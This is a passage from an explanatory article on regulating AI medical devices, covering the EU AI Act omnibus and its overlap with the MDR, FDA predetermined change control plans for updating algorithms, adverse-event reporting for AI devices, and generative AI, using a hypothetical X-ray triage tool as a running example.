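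The European Commission responded to complaints about double regulation with two separate proposals in late 2025. One, dated 19 November, became the omnibus. It sought to delay the high-risk duties, which were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, and to make their start depend on the availability of standards and other support.

The European Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 would revise the MDR and move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to Section A products, but very little of the Act applies directly to Section B products. For those, the EU is meant to write equivalent AI requirements into the law for each product. The X-ray company's AI duties would then come from device law.

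The European Parliament tried to make this move sooner, voting by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to include it in the omnibus, as Medical Device Network reported. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep both sets of duties, and its position prevailed, according to the trade association MedTech Europe. Only machinery moved to Section B. Parliament gave the omnibus final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The omnibus entered into force on 27 July.

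Device makers now have until 2 August 2028 to comply. The deadline for the high-risk uses in Annex III is earlier, 2 December 2027, and might apply to the X-ray tool if it counts as an emergency triage system. The delay gives the EU time to finish the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline it has since updated.

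The delay also gives the X-ray company a reason to sell its first copy in the EU before the duties begin. If it does so lawfully, it can keep selling the same version without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. However, providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline could matter a good deal in countries where the state runs most hospitals, if those hospitals count as public authorities.

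The omnibus mostly defers action on overlapping requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt legal acts that lift particular AI Act duties where laws such as the MDR already give equal or better protection. It must also publish guidelines on combining the two systems by 1 August 2027. Until those acts apply, device makers have to plan for both laws in full.

Small companies get more definite help. The 2024 Act already provided for a simplified technical documentation form for them, which notified bodies must accept, but the Commission still has to produce it. The omnibus extends this option to somewhat larger companies. A simplified quality system, previously available only to firms with fewer than ten employees, is now open to all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises. A start-up in which a large corporation owns a quarter of the shares might therefore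 not qualify.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. This criticism seems too harsh on the help for small companies and the interim arrangement for notified bodies, but it is a fair description of the overlap between the two laws, where the result depends on what the Commission does in 2027.

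The MDR revision could still move medical devices to Section B. Gilbert welcomes the idea, with the "major caveat" that nobody knows when or if it will happen, and he expects a disorderly transition. Team-NB argues that developers would face the same requirements after the move, because the AI Act's rules would reappear in the MDR's safety and performance requirements. Companies would still benefit from having one set of definitions.

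According to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. On 25 November 2026, the Spanish health news site Redacción Médica reported that the vote on simplifying the device rules would take place in December (*La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). The revision can't become law until the Council also agrees to it.

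## Algorithms that change after authorisation

The FDA assessed one version of the X-ray tool's software before clearing it. A year later, the company may have retrained the model on images from more hospitals, and the tool may sort the radiologist's list differently. Regulators have to decide how much a product can change from the version they assessed before they review it again.

A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new data while in use, so it might flag an image in June that it would not have flagged in May. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA said that the AI software it had authorised so far was typically locked, and that changes to such software would probably need another review.

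Locking an algorithm doesn't guarantee that it keeps working, because patients, scanners and clinical habits change. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* (Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis. Its makers built it on data from 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, and outside researchers later found that it identified the onset of sepsis poorly. Old data may not have been the cause, but regular updates based on its performance in use would have given the makers a chance to fix it.

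A model updated with new cases can lose what it learned from earlier ones, a failure that computer scientists call catastrophic forgetting.

### Moving a tool to a new hospital

Minssen and colleagues (2020) list training set bias and contextual bias as separate international issues. Training set bias comes from data that represent some patients badly. Contextual bias arises when a tool works less well outside the place where its makers developed it. Price (2019) devoted an article, *Medical AI and Contextual Bias*, to contextual bias. According to a summary from LML, Aboy's research centre at Cambridge, medical machine learning also needs policies tailored to low- and middle-income countries, where conditions are likely to differ most from those at the original hospital.

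The X-ray tool could have this problem even within rich countries. If a disease is common in one hospital's images and rare in another's, a model trained on both can score well partly by recognising which hospital an image came from, which doesn't help at a third hospital. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports a related finding, that the model with the best average performance could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. Retraining on local images is an obvious remedy, but a good average score afterwards could hide the same problem.

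Two years after the 2020 paper, Minssen and Louise Druedahl, without Aboy, gave a talk with the same title and included the "update problem" among the challenges. They concluded that regulation lagged behind the use of the technology and that the uncertainty was a risk for manufacturers.

The term comes from *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), by Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen. Gerke and Cohen were also among Aboy's co-authors on the 2020 paper. Babic and colleagues asked whether a regulator should authorise only the version it has examined or also allow a version that learns. They advised concentrating more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment than on plans for future changes. They thought the important questions were whether the software is reliable on new data and whether it treats similar patients similarly.

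Monitoring can catch failures that nobody foresaw, which a plan can't do, but only after patients have been exposed and only if someone notices. The US has put more weight on planning.

### The American answer

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a company describes future changes to its device for the FDA to authorise in advance. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company that follows its authorised plan doesn't have to file a new 510(k) or a premarket approval supplement for each change.

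The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It replaced a December 2024 version, which the law firm Ropes & Gray found largely consistent with the 2023 draft. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a company can propose a plan in a 510(k), a De Novo request or an application for premarket approval.

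A PCCP has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The X-ray company might state that it will retrain the model on images from new hospitals to reduce the number of collapsed lungs it misses.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and test each change. It covers the collection of data, the retraining, the scores that a new version must reach, and the way the company will release the update and inform users.
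- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

The FDA reviews the plan but doesn't normally see the test results before an update reaches hospitals. The company keeps them in its quality records, and an inspector can ask for them later. The FDA therefore relies heavily on the protocol. If the protocol requires only a better average score, the company could follow it and still release a version that does worse for one group of patients.

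Gilbert and colleagues, some of whom worked for digital health companies, considered the FDA's early proposal rational and proportionate, provided that the agency was sufficiently involved in checking performance data from actual use. They also doubted that it was revolutionary. The new system has the FDA examine the acceptable range of changes at the start, rather than each important change when it is ready.

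Section 515C also requires competitors who cite an updated device as a predicate to use the version that the FDA originally authorised, not one changed under the plan. Otherwise they could claim equivalence to software that no FDA reviewer had assessed.

The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, so a company can propose a different kind of plan. Most companies will probably follow the guidance anyway, because the FDA still has to authorise whatever they propose.

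### The European answer

The MDR has no exemption for software that learns. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about any change to an approved device that may affect safety or performance. The notified body then decides whether to assess the whole device again or only the change. If it assesses only the change, it issues an addendum to the certificate.

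The MDR also requires software to be repeatable. A company that retrains its model twice a year could reasonably argue that each version gives repeatable results. That argument seems hard to make for software that changes between one patient and the next.

The AI Act is more permissive. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes to a learning system that the provider specified at the first assessment. The European Commission's 2021 draft included this exemption. Gilbert and colleagues complained at the time that the draft didn't detail what a plan for such changes should contain, and Hogan Lovells still found no specific EU guidance on this after the Act became law.

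An exemption under one law is of limited use if the other law still requires a review. In their joint guidance of 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board therefore recommended that notified bodies read the MDR in line with Article 43(4) of the AI Act, so that a change exempt under the AI Act wouldn't count as a change under the MDR either. But the guidance isn't binding. Hogan Lovells notes that notified bodies tend to be strict, partly because European case law has increased their risk of liability. A notified body that skips a review could later be accused of ignoring the MDR.

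A device sold before the AI Act's duties begin may never have had a first assessment under the Act, and it stays exempt only until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a retraining plan in its MDR file would preserve the exemption.

The Coordination Group and the AI Board have indicated that more detailed EU guidance will probably draw on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The IMDRF has published guidance on PCCPs for software, according to the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). If the EU adopts something close to it, one plan might work in both the EU and the US with modest changes.

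### Three updates to the X-ray tool

Suppose the company first wants to retrain the tool on images from ten new hospitals without changing its purpose. If the FDA has authorised a PCCP that covers this, the company runs the tests in the plan's protocol and releases the new version if it passes. Without a PCCP, the company has to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and file a new 510(k) if it could. That 510(k) can include a PCCP to cover later retraining.

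In the EU, whether the same update needs a new review depends much more on the notified body. If the company specified the retraining method and the limits on performance in its first assessment under the AI Act, it has a good argument that no new assessment is necessary. A cautious notified body might still insist on reviewing the change under the MDR. Two companies with identical plans could therefore get different answers, and the one with the stricter notified body would have to wait.

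The second update trains the tool to flag signs of pneumonia as well. The US and EU systems would treat this change in largely the same way. A PCCP is meant for changes within the device's intended use, and this update gives the tool a new medical task, so the company would probably need a new 510(k), perhaps with its own earlier version as the predicate. In the EU, it would need its notified body's approval. Once the AI Act's duties apply, it would probably also need a new assessment under the Act, because Hogan Lovells expects the exemption to cover only gradual changes that leave the device's function and intended use substantially the same. The company would also have to check whether the new disease moves the tool into a higher class under Rule 11.

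In the third and hardest update, the company lets the tool learn in daily use, adjusting itself from radiologists' reports without anyone checking each new version. FDA guidance allows a PCCP to include automatic updates, but the company would have to show that an automatic test can block a bad update. That test needs correct answers to compare with the tool's output, and the radiologists' reports may not be independent of the tool. If the software misses a collapsed lung and ranks the image low, a radiologist who sees it late in a long shift might miss it too, and the software would then learn from a report that wrongly confirmed its ranking.

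If copies of the same product learned separately at each hospital, they would become different from one another. A patient might get a better result at one hospital than at another, and the regulator could learn little about either copy from a test of the original version. The FDA has funded research on this type of problem. Its *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a project with the University of California, San Francisco, begun in December 2020, to find statistical methods that let algorithms change continuously and safely.

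EU law provides for this third update more directly than US law, since Article 43(4) expressly covers systems that continue to learn. But "pre-determined" changes are hard to define when the company doesn't know what the software will learn, and the MDR still requires repeatability. A company would be wise to expect refusal in both markets unless it keeps the learning within narrow limits and tests each version before use.

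### What adverse-event reports reveal

If an update goes wrong despite the plan, someone has to detect the problem. In the US, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this reporting works for AI devices. Stern, who co-wrote the De Novo paper with Aboy, is also a co-author of this one. The abstract refers to about 950 devices, but the final dataset has 823, all cleared through the 510(k) pathway, and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

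Two product categories account for 594 of the 943 reports. One contains a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes, and the other a blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth. Babic and colleagues caution that this doesn't show either product is worse than others. Nobody knows how often hospitals and patients used each device, and these manufacturers may be more careful about reporting.

The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices. Its own breakdown by category contradicts this, since the four largest categories together account for only 82%.

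None of the reports gives the location of the event, and 32% lack its date, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general. The reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13% for devices in general. The location is among the first things an investigator would want to know, because an AI tool may work at one hospital and fail at another. The classifications are also unreliable. The database records two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device.

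Better record-keeping would solve only part of this problem. The FDA's categories of malfunction, injury and death suit a broken pump better than a model whose accuracy slowly declines. Babic and colleagues describe two causes of such a decline. In covariate shift, the patients change, for example because a hospital starts to treat older people. In concept drift, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes. Neither looks like a malfunction to a radiologist, because radiologists see one image at a time and know that the tool sometimes misses a case.

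Price similarly argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that regular reporting does not cover worse performance in specific groups. Even a hospital that notices such a problem has no obvious way to tell others.

This evidence weakens the case for relying on monitoring, at least as the US now does it. A small number of reports about an AI device doesn't show that its updates are safe. The evidence doesn't refute the 2019 argument, because Babic and colleagues wanted active checks on how software performs, whereas MAUDE relies mostly on complaints. A PCCP could require such checks, for instance by making the company compare the X-ray tool's rankings with final diagnoses at several hospitals every few months. Until checks like these are routine, safety depends mostly on the tests before each release.

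### General-purpose models inside devices

In their 2024 paper on the AI Act, Aboy and colleagues expect the Act to be hard to apply alongside the MDR when a manufacturer builds another company's large language model into a diagnostic device, because such a model may have many uses that nobody can specify in advance.

The legal starting point seems clear, since the device as a whole still has an intended use and its manufacturer is responsible for it. Later updates to the model are harder to deal with. If the model's developer releases a new version, the X-ray tool's written explanations might change even though the tool's manufacturer changed nothing. The manufacturer could insist on a fixed version of the model, but the developer may stop supporting it. It would be difficult to write a PCCP for updates that another company designs, possibly without disclosing how.

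American regulators haven't settled this either. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices with generative AI, asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper's framework considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, which represents device makers and AI developers among others, supports the approach but wants the FDA to refine it. The framework could help sort devices with broad uses, but the FDA would still need an intended use to decide whether a product is a device.

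The FDA has received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

### Fixed law and the British alternative

The paper's last concern is that AI legislation goes out of date too quickly, and language models are also the main example here. The first version of the AI Act made no provision for generative AI, so lawmakers had to add rules for it late in the negotiations, in 2023. Aboy and colleagues call the long negotiations lucky, because if the EU had legislated faster, it would have adopted a law that was already out of date.

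Gilbert and colleagues point out that the MDR doesn't mention machine learning, although the EU adopted it in 2017. It still applies to AI devices, which shows that broadly worded law can cover new technology. The problems come from particular provisions, such as the repeatability requirement, that lawmakers wrote with older software in mind.

The EU can amend its laws, but the 2026 omnibus took about eight months and mostly postponed the duties for devices. The FDA can revise guidance without Congress, and it issued a draft and two final versions on PCCPs between 2023 and 2025. However, its power to excuse companies from new submissions came from Congress.

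Aboy and colleagues contrast the EU with the UK, where the government chose five principles for AI: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability and governance, and contestability (people can challenge a decision). In 2023 the government said it was keeping these principles out of law because rigid requirements could hold back innovation and slow its response to new technology. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies them to medical devices and has issued guidance on AI as a medical device.

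For a device maker, the contrast is smaller than it sounds. The MHRA still enforces binding device law, so the X-ray company couldn't sell its tool in Britain by following five principles alone. It avoids a second, general law on AI there, but has less certainty about what the regulator will expect of a new kind of product. At a medical technology conference in October 2026, British and American officials were still discussing how to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.
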